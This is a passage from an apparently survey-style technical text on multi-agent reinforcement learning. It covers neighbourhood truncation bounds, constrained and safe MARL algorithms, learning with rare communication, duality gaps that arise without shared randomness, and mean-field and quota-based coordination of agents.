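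Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards, starting from joint state $s$ and joint action $a$. Take two starting situations that are identical within $\kappa$ hops of agent $i$ but different farther away. Influence travels at most one hop per step, so the difference cannot affect agent $i$'s reward before step $\kappa+1$. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of all remaining rewards:

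$$|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')|\le\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

An agent that estimates $Q_i$ from the states and actions within $\kappa$ hops therefore makes an error of at most this size. Qu and colleagues write the general bound as $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$, and the argument above gives $\rho=\gamma$. If the influence of an agent's starting point on its behaviour also shrinks by a factor $\mu$ per step, the bound decays faster, with $\rho=\gamma\mu$.

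The table shows the bound as a share of the largest possible value, $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The last column assumes that the influence of the start halves at every step.

| Hops included, $\kappa$ | $\gamma=0.7$ | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.95$, influence halves each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 49% | 90% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 34% | 86% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 12% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 57% | under 0.1% |

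Discounting alone is therefore enough only for short-sighted agents. With $\gamma=0.95$, it takes 44 hops to bring the bound below 10%. With no discounting, the argument fails. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that influence still decays exponentially with distance in that case if the interactions between agents are weak enough. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) confirms that the discounted bound still holds with $\rho=\gamma$ if agents may also base their actions on their neighbours' states.

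The learning algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents keep their policies fixed for many steps while each estimates its own $Q_i$ from what happens within $\kappa$ hops. In the second, each agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the sum of these estimates over all agents within $\kappa$ hops, so it accounts for its effect on nearby agents but not on the rest. With $\kappa=0$, each agent ignores all the others and is an independent learner. Agents need messages from up to $\kappa$ hops away during training but none afterwards.

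This procedure brings the team close to a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the team's reward is zero. The remaining error is proportional to $\rho^{\kappa+1}$, but the constant is very large. With $\gamma=0.7$, as in the experiments, and $\rho=\gamma$, the bound on the squared gradient exceeds the largest possible squared gradient unless $\kappa$ is at least 13. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks with distance much better than it predicts its size in a particular network.

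One experiment used a line of eight agents in which only the first receives a reward. The other seven would have nothing to learn from if they learned independently, because their own rewards are always zero. As the neighbourhood radius grew to $\kappa=4$ hops, the gap to the optimum shrank roughly exponentially. It then levelled off, partly because larger neighbourhoods are harder to learn about. Most of the improvement came from the first hop. This is partly due to the example's design, because an agent that takes the right action reaches the good state at least 80% of the time, whatever the agents farther along the line do.

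In the other experiment, 36 users on a grid sent data packets through shared access points, and packets failed when two users chose the same point. Learners with one or two hops of information did better than independent learners and than a standard random-access rule that used the reliability of each access point, but the second hop added little. The theorem can hardly explain this success, because the training time it requires grows with the size of the learner's table. A user in the middle of the grid has eight neighbours, and each of these nine users has four possible queue states and up to five actions, so a full table for $\kappa=1$ could have $20^9$ entries, about 500 billion.

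Truncation by distance is useful in sparse networks, where each agent has few others within a few hops. If all devices share a single server, each is one hop from every other, so an agent has to consider the whole team even with $\kappa=1$. Unlike truncation, a price or a total load can summarise this kind of coupling in one number.

### Adding limits on costs

Safety constraints also link agents, because one agent's behaviour can use up what another is allowed. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds such constraints to a networked team. Each agent has its own reward and safety constraints, but the constraints depend on everyone's actions. The agents exchange information only with their neighbours.

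Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Dec-PG, is a primal-dual method. The Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers but generally not concave in the policy parameters, so the algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point but not to the best joint policy. Lu and colleagues describe it as the first decentralised policy-gradient method for coupled safety constraints with a known rate of convergence.

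Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, combine multipliers with $\kappa$-hop truncation. Each agent has its own safety constraints, and the team maximises the sum of local objectives. These objectives and constraints can be nonlinear functions of the occupation measure, which allows goals such as exploring widely or avoiding risk.

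An ordinary learner needs a reward for each step, so the method replaces a nonlinear objective with its slope at the current policy, called a *shadow reward*. Suppose an agent's objective includes a penalty of $x^2$, where $x$ is the share of time it spends in a dangerous state. If the agent now spends 30% of its time there, the slope is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so the learner applies a penalty of 0.6 to each step in that state. It recalculates the penalty as the agent's behaviour changes. Agents exchange information only within $\kappa$ hops. They approach a stationary point, with an error from this truncation that shrinks exponentially in $\kappa$.

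A stationary point of the Lagrangian can still be worse than the best feasible joint policy. Adjusting the multipliers may not close the gap, because strong duality fails even in constrained Markov potential games, as Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues point out.

Agents that update simultaneously can also lose the gain that each would have made alone. In the example of the two rovers, the total is 10 when both visit their private sites. It rises to 14 if only the first rover switches to the border site and to 16 if only the second does, but stays at 10 if both switch at once. If they take turns, whichever rover goes first switches, and the other then has no reason to follow. Taking turns guarantees that no update lowers the total, but the order can determine which local optimum the team reaches.

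Zhang et al. (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, update the agents' policies in sequence. Each agent optimises a policy that depends on its $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood, using bounds on how much a limited policy change can alter rewards and costs, and on how much truncating to that neighbourhood distorts the estimates. They prove that sequential updates can improve the joint policy while meeting the safety constraints. Their practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, replaces the exact constrained updates with a version of MAPPO that uses multipliers. On benchmark tasks, it improved rewards and satisfied the constraints with only local interactions in training. Sequential updates require the agents to agree on an order, and a full pass takes longer as the team grows.

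DeCOM splits each agent's policy into two parts. A base policy proposes an action with a high reward, and the agent shares this proposal with its neighbours. A second policy then corrects the proposal to keep costs within their limits. For example, a device might propose sending 8 units of data and reduce this to 5 after learning what its neighbours intend to send. Training alternates between raising the reward, without constraints, and reducing cost violations. The policy updates provably converge under certain conditions, and DeCOM has been tested with up to 500 agents. However, the agents are trained centrally and need a round of messages before every action, so DeCOM suits a team with reliable links to nearby agents better than one that has to learn with little communication.

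In *Decentralised Q-learning for Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes with a Satisfiability Criterion*, Keval and Borkar (2023) drop the reward and instead bound each agent's long-run average cost. The team only has to find behaviour that keeps every agent below its bound. The agents' actions together determine the next state, but an agent's cost at each step depends on its own action and not on the others'. These bounds limit the cost an agent incurs, whereas the quotas discussed earlier limit the resource it takes from the others.

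Suppose one joint policy gives two agents average costs of 2 and 5, another gives them 5 and 2, and each agent's average cost must be at most 4. Either policy alone violates one agent's bound, but using each half the time gives both agents an average of 3.5. A learner can find this alternation by minimising a weighted sum of the costs and giving more weight to whichever agent is above its bound. This idea comes from David Blackwell's 1956 *approachability theorem*, which describes when a player in a repeated game can steer several average payoffs towards a target at once.

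In Keval and Borkar's algorithm, the agents compute the weighted sum by *gossip*, repeatedly averaging their numbers with those of their neighbours. Ordinary gossip would weight all the costs equally, so the algorithm adjusts the averaging to give more weight to the costs of agents above their bounds. Unequal transmitters had the same effect by accident in the earlier example. Q-learning then improves the policies for the current weights. Keval and Borkar prove that, under mild conditions, every agent approximately meets its bound. The weights must change more slowly than the learning, and the gossip must keep up with both, so neighbours must communicate often. In later methods, agents instead use consensus to agree on the price of a shared resource.

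### Learning between rare messages

In most of these methods, agents exchange messages at every training step. In Xiong and Singh's model, agents access their shared data store only in occasional communication rounds, so updates between rounds rely on data the agents collected under older policies.

The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which weights each old sample by its probability under the current policies divided by its probability under the policies that collected it. Suppose ten other agents each offloaded with probability 0.5 when the team collected the data and now do so with probability 0.9. A sample in which all ten offloaded gets a weight of $1.8^{10}$, about 357, and one in which none did gets almost zero. A few samples then dominate the estimate, and by a common rule of thumb, 1,000 old samples would be worth only about 7 new ones.

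*Base policy prediction* reduces this problem by collecting data for policies that the agents have not reached yet. In a simple game without states, let $\hat\ell_i(a_i)$ be the estimated average reward when agent $i$ chooses $a_i$ and the others follow their current policies. A standard update, the natural policy gradient, multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta\,\hat\ell_i(a_i))$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the estimates stayed the same, the policy after $k$ more updates would be

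$$\tilde\pi_i^{t+k}(a_i)\propto\pi_i^t(a_i)\,\exp\big(\eta\,k\,\hat\ell_i(a_i)\big).$$

When a communication round is due, the agents compute these predicted policies, collect samples under them and share all the samples in that one round. At each later update, an agent uses the samples from the policy predicted for that time. In the example, 1,000 samples would be worth about 820 new ones if the prediction for the other agents had been 0.85 instead of 0.9.

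After a communication round, all the agents have the same data, so each can predict how the others' policies change without further messages. Each can also tell when these predictions have become too inaccurate. A new round starts when the estimated rewards have moved too far from those used in the predictions, or after a maximum number of updates.

The agents aim for a joint policy that none of them can improve by more than about $\varepsilon$ on its own. Reaching it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ policy updates, and one round can cover up to about $1/\varepsilon^{1/4}$ of them, so the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3/4}$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes about 5.6 times as many rounds.

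Xiong and Singh compare this with earlier methods whose communication grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ or faster. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, and leaving out all other factors, those methods need at least 10,000 rounds instead of about 32. But their totals include communication for every sample, and sharing samples in batches would remove much of it. With one round per policy update, communication would grow as $1/\varepsilon$, which gives 100 rounds. Prediction itself accounts for the reduction from 100 to 32.

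Base policy prediction saves messages but needs more samples: their number grows as $1/\varepsilon^{11/4}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the most sample-efficient method in the comparison. That method guarantees a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents may need a shared source of randomness, such as the coin that allowed two devices to take turns. Base policy prediction produces a product policy, which needs no shared randomness.

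The guarantee also requires that, throughout learning, each agent keeps at least some fixed probability on its best actions, and that these are better than the next best by at least some fixed gap. Exact ties are harmless because tied actions count as best together. Near-ties weaken the bound considerably, for example when offloading and waiting are almost equally good for a device. If both the probability and the gap are 0.1, one factor in the bound on the final error is about 10,000.

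In the first experiment, three agents with ten actions each learned for 5,000 episodes. With base policy prediction and 10 communication rounds, they did as well as agents that communicated in all 5,000 episodes. Agents that used ordinary importance sampling with 10 rounds did worse. In a congestion game, agents using base policy prediction earned higher rewards than those using alternatives that communicated equally rarely.

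Xiong and Singh then added the idea to MAPPO and tested it on two simulated navigation and communication tasks and three video-game battles, with teams of up to ten agents. Agents that communicated a tenth as often as usual learned more slowly but reached similar final results, while ordinary MAPPO failed at that interval. In the battles, however, the agents communicated at the usual rate until they were winning 30% of the time, so these results do not cover teams that have to start learning with rare messages.

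The method extends to tasks with states by solving a simple game for each state, working backwards from the last step. The number of communication rounds also grows with the square of the number of joint states and the cube of the number of steps. The method therefore avoids the exponential number of joint actions but not the exponential number of joint states. Twenty devices with ten local states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, so the guarantee is useful in practice only when the agents share a small global state. The method also needs a shared store, so devices that can reach only their neighbours would first have to relay every sample to the rest of the team.

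## When a shared constraint cannot be priced exactly, 2023 to 2024

Researchers extended primal-dual methods from single agents to teams before anyone had checked whether strong duality still holds for teams. The proof for Safe Dec-PG shows convergence only to a stationary point. The proof for DeCOM, as Chen and colleagues point out, covers the correcting policy only while the base policy stays fixed. Neither proof shows that the best Lagrange multipliers lead to the best joint policy. In 2023 and 2024 two groups proved that they may not, because a constraint can make it necessary to randomise, and agents that cannot communicate have to randomise separately.

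Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues had already described the underlying problem in *Towards a formalization of teamwork with resource constraints*, where a team maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected use of resources within a limit.

### Two agents that have to match

Suppose two agents each choose A or B once, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same action. Both choosing A strains one resource and both choosing B strains another, so each of these two outcomes may occur with probability at most one half. If the agents see the same coin toss, they can both choose A on heads and B on tails, so they always match and earn 1.

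Without a shared coin, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents choose A. The team's problem is

$$\max_{p,q}\;pq+(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad pq\le\tfrac12,\;\;(1-p)(1-q)\le\tfrac12.$$

When the first limit binds, $pq=\tfrac12$, and the chance that both agents choose B is $\tfrac32-(p+q)$. This chance is largest when $p$ and $q$ are equal, at about 0.707. The agents then both choose A half the time and both choose B 8.6% of the time, for an expected reward of $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.586. They make different choices in the remaining 41.4% of cases.

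Now charge $\lambda_A$ when both choose A and $\lambda_B$ when both choose B. The dual value is

$$\min_{\lambda_A,\lambda_B\ge0}\;\max\{1-\lambda_A,\;1-\lambda_B,\;0\}+\tfrac12(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)=1,$$

which is the reward with a shared coin. The duality gap is therefore 0.414. Any pair of equal prices between 0 and 1 attains this minimum. At such prices "both A" and "both B" are equally good for the team, but the prices give the agents no way to switch between them together.

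### Where the argument for prices breaks down

For a single agent, strong duality follows from the fact that averaging two attainable occupation measures gives a third. Chen and colleagues show that the occupation measure of a product policy also has to satisfy a quadratic equation for every state $s$, joint action $a$ and agent $m$:

$$\nu(s,a)\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')=\Big(\sum_{a'_m}\nu(s,a'_m,a_{-m})\Big)\Big(\sum_{a'_{-m}}\nu(s,a_m,a'_{-m})\Big),$$

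where $a_{-m}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Dividing both sides by the square of the time spent in $s$ gives the ordinary definition of independence: the probability of a joint action is the probability of agent $m$'s part times the probability of the rest. With two agents and two actions, the equations reduce to $\nu(A,A)\,\nu(B,B)=\nu(A,B)\,\nu(B,A)$. The shared coin violates this, since the left side is ¼ and the right side is 0.

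Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs with added quadratic equations of this kind. Neither limits nor independence causes this difficulty on its own. A single agent with limits only has to solve an ordinary linear program. A team that sees the global state and has no limits always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. Any deterministic joint policy is a product policy, so the agents can follow it while choosing their actions independently.

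This last fact also determines the size of the gap. At fixed prices the team has no limits to respect, so some deterministic joint policy is best, and a central controller that could correlate the agents' actions would do no better. Independent agents and the controller therefore have the same dual value. For the controller, who is a single decision-maker, strong duality holds, so the dual value is also the best reward that correlated actions can earn within the limits. Hence

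$$\Delta=\text{best reward with correlated actions}-\text{best reward with independent actions}.$$

The gap is zero exactly when some optimal correlated policy is also a product policy. This always holds in separable problems with average limits, where only each agent's own shares of time matter.

Chen and colleagues prove by example that the gap can be positive. Two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 in a single state and earn 1 whenever they match. The discount factor is ½, so matching at every step is worth $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. This time the limits are minimums, and the discounted number of steps on which both choose 0 must be at least ⅛, as must the number on which both choose 1. If $p$ and $q$ are the agents' probabilities of choosing 0, the team maximises $2pq+2(1-p)(1-q)$ with each term at least ⅛. The best choices are $p=q=\tfrac14$ and $p=q=\tfrac34$, both worth 1.25. With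 a shared source of randomness, the agents could both choose 0 with probability 1/16 and both choose 1 otherwise, for a total of 2, so the gap is ¾.

The optimal prices in this example are zero because a correlated team can meet both minimums without worsening the shared objective. Prices that reflect such a team's trade-offs therefore give independent agents no reason to randomise.

### A seed or a clock instead of messages

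The gap of ¾ assumes that the agents use the same probabilities at every step. If they share a clock, they can both choose 1 at every step except the fourth, when they both choose 0. The fourth step has weight $(\tfrac12)^3=\tfrac18$, so this schedule meets both minimums and earns 2 without randomness or messages.

A clock is less useful when there is only one decision or when the first step carries most of the weight. In the matching problem with a discount factor of 0.3, the first step carries 70% of the total weight, so the agents already exceed the limit of one half at that step if both choose A or both choose B.

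A random seed agreed beforehand works in these cases too. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) compares two ways of randomising in teams whose members see different things. In one, the team draws a complete joint plan before the run, and each agent follows its own part. In the other, a coordinator who knows only what all the agents know draws new rules for them at every step. With finitely many possible observations, both methods produce the same occupation measures. A single draw before the run can therefore achieve whatever the coordinator can, and agents can make it during their last contact. If each agent instead draws its own plan privately, the team achieves no more than it would with ordinary independent randomising.

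With $K$ limits, the mixture needs at most $K+1$ deterministic joint plans, because each plan corresponds to a point with $K+1$ coordinates (one reward and $K$ costs), and the best mixture lies on the boundary of the region these points span.

With only one draw, however, the limits hold on average over seeds but not within a run. If the matching agents toss once and then repeat their choice many times, they may choose A every time. If a resource can run out during a run, the agents need a new common draw at each step, which they can produce by running the same pseudo-random number generator from the same seed. They must then stay synchronised, because two agents that alternate between A and B never match if one is a step behind.

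### What primal-dual learning still achieves

Chen and colleagues also reanalyse the primal-dual method for teams. In each of $T$ iterations, the agents solve the problem at the current prices almost exactly and then adjust the prices. At the end, the method returns the joint policy of one iteration chosen at random. Its expected reward falls short of the best product policy's by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt T$. For minimum scores $\xi_k$ and expected scores $V_k$, the stated bound on violations is

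$$\sum_k\bar\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\xi_k-V_k)\big]\le O(1/\sqrt T)+2\Delta,$$

where $\bar\lambda_k$ is the highest price that the method allows for limit $k$. More iterations remove the first term but not the second, so the method may settle on policies that break the limits.

Taken literally, this bound fails in Chen and colleagues' own example. The prices there make the agents switch back and forth between "both always 1" and "both always 0", and each of these policies misses one minimum by ⅛. The formula for $\bar\lambda_k$ needs a policy that exceeds both minimums. If that is the policy in which both agents choose evenly at random, $\bar\lambda_k$ is 14.7, and the weighted violation stays at 1.83 however long the method runs, while the bound approaches $2\Delta=1.5$. The mistake is in the proof, which fixes one set of multipliers for the whole run and later lets it vary between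 iterations. A corrected proof still gives the bound for scores averaged over all iterations.

For those averages, the result can be better than the bound. If all the agents use the policy from the same randomly drawn iteration, the draw acts as a shared seed, and their mixture of past policies approaches the best correlated policy. In the example, it earns 2 and gives each score an average of 1. If each agent draws an iteration separately, they match only half the time and earn 1, less than the 1.25 available to independent agents. A primal-dual method for a team should therefore specify how the agents choose among the policies it produces.

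### Learning without prices

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose has no prices. Each iteration has two parts.

1. The agents estimate the constrained scores in random order and stop at the first one that falls short of its minimum by more than a set tolerance.
2. If they find such a score, every agent adjusts its policy to raise it. Otherwise, every agent adjusts its policy to raise the reward.

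All the agents adjust their policies at once, using the natural policy gradient described earlier. The method avoids the duality gap, but has an error term of its own, because the effects of simultaneous changes may not add up. Let $A_k(s,a)$ be the advantage of a joint action over the team's current behaviour, and $A_k^m(s,a_m)$ the advantage of agent $m$'s part on its own. The *advantage gap* is the largest possible difference between the joint advantage and the sum of the individual ones:

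$$D_k=\sup_{\pi,s,a}\Big|A_k(s,a)-\sum_m A_k^m(s,a_m)\Big|.$$

Suppose two agents always choose action 1 and earn a reward of 1 because their actions match. Either agent would lose 1 by switching alone, so the individual advantages of switching sum to $-2$. If both switch, they lose nothing, so the joint advantage is 0 and the advantage gap for this reward is 2. The gap is zero if the value of a joint action is a sum of one term per agent, as in separable problems.

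With $M$ agents, the errors in reward and in the limits are of order $\sqrt{M/(T(1-\gamma)^5)}$ plus a multiple of $D/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the relevant advantage gap. The second term can be large enough to make the general guarantee empty. In the example with the gap of ¾, the theorem's tolerance would be at least 8, although the minimums are only ⅛.

A separate analysis shows that the method still works there with a small step size and a tolerance slightly below zero, which makes the agents aim a little above the minimums. Agents that start with fairly similar policies in a suitable range end up close to $p=q=\tfrac14$ and meet both limits. With a step size of 0.001, the proof guarantees this after about 51,000 updates, but in simulations the policies met the limits after about 2,500.

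A second example reverses the ranking. The team earns 1 only when both agents choose 0, and matches of either kind must add up to at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. The best policy is for both agents always to choose 0, which meets the limit. The primal-dual method finds this policy in one iteration at a price of zero, but the method without prices may never find it. Suppose the first agent chooses 0 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. To match more often, the first agent shifts towards 1 and the second towards 0, by equal amounts. Their probabilities of choosing 0 still add up to 1, and while that holds, the matching score cannot exceed 1. The probabilities also add up to 1 when each agent chooses both actions equally often, a common starting point for learners, and from there neither agent can raise the matching score by changing alone.

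In general, the advantage gap makes the method without prices attractive when agents' effects are nearly additive. Its guarantee also requires fewer samples to bring the reducible part of the error below $\varepsilon$, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ compared with slightly more than $1/\varepsilon^5$ for the primal-dual method.

### Taking turns

A shared constraint can still be priced exactly when only one agent is learning, because that agent faces an ordinary CMDP as long as the others keep their policies fixed. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm on this fact.

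In a *Markov potential game*, each agent may have its own reward, but there is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its expected reward and $\Phi$ change by the same amount. A team with one shared reward is the simplest case, with $\Phi$ equal to the team's value. A *constrained* Markov potential game adds limits on costs that depend on the joint policy, such as an expected number of collisions.

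Alatur and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail in these games, even when the agents share one reward. They therefore look for a *Nash policy* instead of the best joint policy. A Nash policy stays within the limits, and no agent can do better for itself by changing its own behaviour within them. Maximising $\Phi$ within the limits would give such a policy, but the agents usually do not know $\Phi$, and the search becomes intractable as the number of agents grows.

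Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, reaches a Nash policy approximately, with an allowed gain of $\varepsilon$ from changing alone.

1. The agents start from a joint policy that respects the limits.
2. Each agent in turn solves its own CMDP while the others hold still, and works out how much it would gain by switching to the solution.
3. The agent with the largest gain switches, and the others keep their old policies.
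4. The process repeats until no agent would gain more than $\varepsilon/2$.

If each of $n$ agents can earn at most 1 per step over $H$ steps, $\Phi$ can rise by at most $nH$. Every switch raises it by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough. With 20 agents, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the agents solve at most 8,000 CMDPs over 400 rounds. They compare only one number each per round to decide who switches, which suits a low-bandwidth channel. But 19 of the 20 solutions in each round go unused, and each agent has to know the others' policies or learn their effects by trial while the others keep their policies fixed.

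Every intermediate policy must respect the limits. If the solver allows small violations, the process could get stuck at a joint policy that breaks the limits. Finding a starting policy that respects them can also be hard. With a single limit, the agents can minimise the quantity it bounds as an ordinary team problem, and the deterministic solution splits into one policy per agent. There is generally no such shortcut with several limits on joint behaviour.

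When the agents have to learn the transition probabilities, the number of samples depends on what they can sample. With a simulator that they can query for any state and action, the bound is of order

$$\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2}$$

up to logarithms and a smaller term, where $|S|$ is the number of global states, $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions and $\zeta$ a measure of slack. If they can explore only by acting, and must respect the limit while they learn, it rises to order $n|S|^2H^{10}\sum_i|A_i|/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$, where $c$ is a slack no larger than $\zeta$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then takes 32 times as many samples instead of eight. The agents' numbers of actions add up instead of multiplying, but the number of global states still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Both bounds cover only one limit, because the single-agent solvers behind them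 do.

The slack condition is restrictive because each agent must be able to bring the cost below the limit on its own, whatever the others do. A capacity limit for a large group does not meet this condition, because if 19 devices offload constantly, the twentieth cannot bring average use below four. The sample bounds therefore do not apply to such a limit, but the convergence result for a known model does, since it requires only a starting policy that meets the limit.

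Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm with known transitions on a four-by-four grid, where two robots had to reach a target in six steps with at most 0.1 expected collisions. In the resulting policy, one robot always takes the same route, while the other takes a colliding route with probability 0.1. In one solution to the price problem, the robots collide every time.

### Why a Nash policy may not be good for the team

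Turn-taking can stop well below the best product policy. In the matching problem, suppose the first agent always chooses A and the second chooses A half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. The second agent cannot choose A more often without breaking the limit, and choosing it less often lowers the reward. The first agent gains nothing by changing, since the two choices match half the time whatever it does. The algorithm therefore stops immediately, although two independent agents could earn 0.586 and two with a shared coin could earn 1.

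When each agent has its own reward, the joint policy with the highest $\Phi$ may still be poor for the group. In the first server example, the potential adds up what each device gained when it joined, which is $6+5+\dots+(7-n)$ for $n$ users. This sum is highest with six or seven users, but the total gain is then only 6 or 0, respectively, compared with a possible 12. Agents that maximise such a potential overuse the resource, which a shared objective should prevent. A limit of four users would remove the loss here, so the choice of limits matters as much as the algorithm that enforces them.

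### Dropping the turns

Learning in turns is slow, and somebody has to keep track of the turns. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all the agents learn at the same time. Each agent sees the shared state and its own actions and rewards. At every stage, it looks for an improvement close to its current policy, which limits the harm from simultaneous changes. It switches between reducing the shared cost and raising its own reward, much as in Chen and colleagues' method without prices. Under technical conditions on the constraints, the agents provably approach an approximate Nash policy. They exchange no policies or prices, but each has to know how large the shared cost is, so a system would still have to broadcast it if agents could not observe it.

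Kahe and Kebriaei keep the prices but remove the coordinator. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, every agent has its own critic and its own estimate of each price, and uses messages from its neighbours to bring these estimates into agreement. The algorithm builds on the actor-critic method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Agents can keep their objective and constraint costs private, as they can their rewards in the earlier method, but both methods require every agent to observe the global state and the joint action.

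Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the price estimates come to agree and that learning converges to an equilibrium. They choose to solve the dual problem because it suits a distributed system better, and accept that its value may differ from that of the original problem. Agreement on the prices does not remove this difference, so the two matching agents could agree exactly on both prices and still be unable to match without breaking a limit.

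The choice between these methods depends on both the problem and the communication channel. Turn-taking keeps the team within its limits throughout but needs a schedule. Simultaneous learning needs the least communication, and its guarantee is just as local as that of turn-taking. Distributed prices are most attractive when the gap is expected to be small, for example because the agents affect one another mainly through total resource use.

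### Theorems that seem to rule the gap out

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state a theorem that appears to contradict all this. It covers teams whose members have different information, with a discounted infinite horizon and bounded constraint costs. Under these conditions, according to the theorem, strong duality holds even though each agent randomises on its own, with "no common randomness". But the matching problem meets these conditions if nothing happens after the first step, and it has a duality gap of 0.414.

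The proof fails because it relies on a minimax theorem whose convexity conditions are not met. The theorem requires a convex set of policies and a Lagrangian (here a cost to minimise) that is convex on that set. Khan and Subramanian let each agent independently draw its whole policy at random from its own distribution. The expected Lagrangian is linear in the joint distribution of these draws, but the set of allowed joint distributions is not convex, because an average of two product distributions is usually not a product distribution. Averaging each agent's distribution separately does give a convex set, but the Lagrangian is not convex on it. In the matching problem, averaging "both A" and "both B" separately for each agent makes the agents choose by independent fair coin flips, so they earn 0.5 on average instead of 1.

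The argument works if the agents draw their policies jointly. The 2025 paper by the same authors states that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation across the team. The duality theorem applies to teams that share a seed, so it does not conflict with the gap in teams without one. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), a longer version of the earlier work, presents a learning method that trains the agents centrally and has them act separately. The agents would therefore need a shared seed at execution for the theorem to apply.

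A later theorem, in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025), has the same problem. It states that strong duality holds if every agent can always bring the cost strictly below the limit on its own. Suppose two agents earn 2 when both choose A, 1 when both choose B and nothing otherwise, and the limit is that they may both choose A at most half the time. Either agent can keep the cost below the limit by choosing B, so the condition is met. The agents earn 1.5 on average if they follow a shared coin flip, but at most about 1.09 if they choose independently. The paper's algorithm ends by drawing one past iteration for all the agents, which again gives them shared randomness. The resulting mixture can therefore do well on average even though the product policies that Feng and colleagues set out to find cannot.

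For agents with separate interests, a *correlated equilibrium* includes the shared signal as part of the solution. The signal gives each agent a recommended action, and no agent can gain by departing from it. *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) extends this to games with constraints, considering only departures that satisfy them. Guaranteeing that such an equilibrium exists requires a strong slack condition when each agent has its own constraints on joint behaviour, but a much weaker one when all agents share the same constraints.

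### Large groups of interchangeable agents

A large group of interchangeable agents can be easier to analyse than a small one. In the *mean-field approximation*, each agent reacts only to its own state and to the proportions of the group in each state and taking each action. In a large group, these proportions change almost predictably, as they do for restless bandits, so one policy for a typical agent can replace the whole joint policy.

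Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022) showed in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this also works with limits on long-run costs. If each of $N$ agents has $|X|$ local states and $|U|$ actions, the error of the approximation is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}.$$

Having a hundred times as many agents therefore reduces it tenfold. The $\sqrt{|U|}$ term disappears if rewards, costs and transitions depend on the group's states but not on the proportions taking each action. The problem no longer grows with the number of agents, and the agents have less to communicate. If they all know the model and the starting proportions, each can work out the expected path of those proportions in advance instead of asking the others for their states.

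The error rate compares a finite group with an infinite one. It does not measure the duality gap, which can persist however large the group becomes. Suppose a large crowd splits into random pairs and each pair faces the matching problem. On average, at most half of all pairs may both choose A, and at most half may both choose B. If a proportion $x$ of the crowd chooses A, about $x^2$ of the pairs both choose A and $(1-x)^2$ both choose B. The best proportion is again 0.707, and the average reward is again 0.586. A single coin toss that everyone could see would raise the average reward to 1. Mondal and colleagues solve the infinite-group problem with a primal-dual method, which would have the same difficulty with this crowd as with two agents.

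In the earlier example, the relative gap shrank as more two-unit agents joined, because they affected one another only through their total use. In the crowd of pairs, each agent's reward depends on what its partner does, no matter how many pairs there are.

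## Coordinating agents through limits on their own behaviour, 2023 to 2025

Fox and colleagues' framework, Decentralized Coordination via CMDPs (DCC), coordinates devices that share a congested server. Only the number of other users affects a device, so, unlike an agent in the matching problem, it does not need to know which action a particular partner has chosen. Each device has a quota for offloading, forecasts congestion from the other devices' quotas, and solves its own constrained problem. The devices occasionally change the quotas to improve the group's total reward.

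### Replacing the other devices with their quotas

In the true reward, a device that offloads loses $d(n)$, where $n$ is the number of devices on the server at that step. Let $q_i$ be the share of steps in which device $i$ may offload, and let $m_i=\sum_{j\ne i}q_j$ be the sum of the other quotas. DCC replaces the actual number of users with a forecast:

$$\hat r_i=u_i-\mathbb{1}[a_i=\text{offload}]\;d(1+m_i).$$

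As long as the quotas stay fixed, $m_i$ is constant, so the reward of device $i$ depends only on its own state and action. The reward no longer changes as the other devices learn, and the device doesn't need to know how many others used the server at each step, though it does need to know the penalty function $d$.

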